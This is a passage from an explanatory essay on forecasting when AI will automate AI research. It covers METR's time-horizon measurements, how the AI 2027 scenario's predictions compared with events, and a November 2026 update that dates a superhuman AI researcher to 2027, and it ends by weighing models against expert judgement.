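The newest models start from what AI systems can already do. A simple version extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR measured at about three hours with 80% success in May 2026. Suppose that AI could take over AI research once it could handle tasks that take a working month, or 160 hours, which is 5.7 doublings away. AI would reach that point in spring 2028 if the time horizon doubles every four months, or in early 2030 if it doubles every eight. Models that include feedback give earlier dates, because AI that helps with research shortens the later doublings.

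Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project used a model of this kind for AI 2027, a scenario they published in April 2025. It described AI systems that fully automate programming and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress would take about eighteen months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

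The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph, which the team had drawn incorrectly. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% for the original February data, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure. They graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

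If progress had continued at 65% of the forecast pace, the jump to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computation and staff. By then it had built a new model, and its forecasts kept changing. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

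A larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define its arrival as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

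The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. So they tried several simpler calculations and reran the model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

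| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up in software research per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Main model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

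The methods agree quite well, but most rely on METR's report or on information from Anthropic, so one misleading source could affect several rows. METR gave only a rough estimate and wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. The team also hadn't worked out why its model's forecast had been so far off, so it hadn't yet corrected the error, even if the new forecast fits the latest data.

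AI 2027 also shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on what is measured. In July 2026, overall progress was still behind the scenario, but in November, by the team's reading of METR's report, AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Models against judgement

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, Cotra's model will have done better than the best-known collections of opinion from around 2020. Her date of 2050 would be nearly twenty years too late, compared with almost thirty for the researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 and nearly forty for the typical Metaculus forecast. But these forecasts weren't all about quite the same event. Cotra also spent over a year on the question and discussed it with people who took early dates seriously, and someone with her knowledge and colleagues might have said 2050 without a model.

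Building models hasn't made forecasters agree either. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject, discuss when AI will be able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra's median was 13 years, Kokotajlo's was 4 and Erdil's was 40. At least two of these must be badly wrong, so even a lot of careful work doesn't guarantee an accurate date.

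The evidence for simple models is somewhat stronger for short forecasts. In the 2022 tournament on long-term risks, individual participants couldn't beat a rule that extended the current trend. A fair test for AGI would compare each forecaster's dates from before and after building a model with the date AGI actually arrived. Until someone runs that test and AGI arrives, a handful of models built by unusually interested people can't establish that modelling makes dates more accurate.

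The November forecast should be testable sooner than most. If companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, readers can check which of the published extrapolations failed and by how much.
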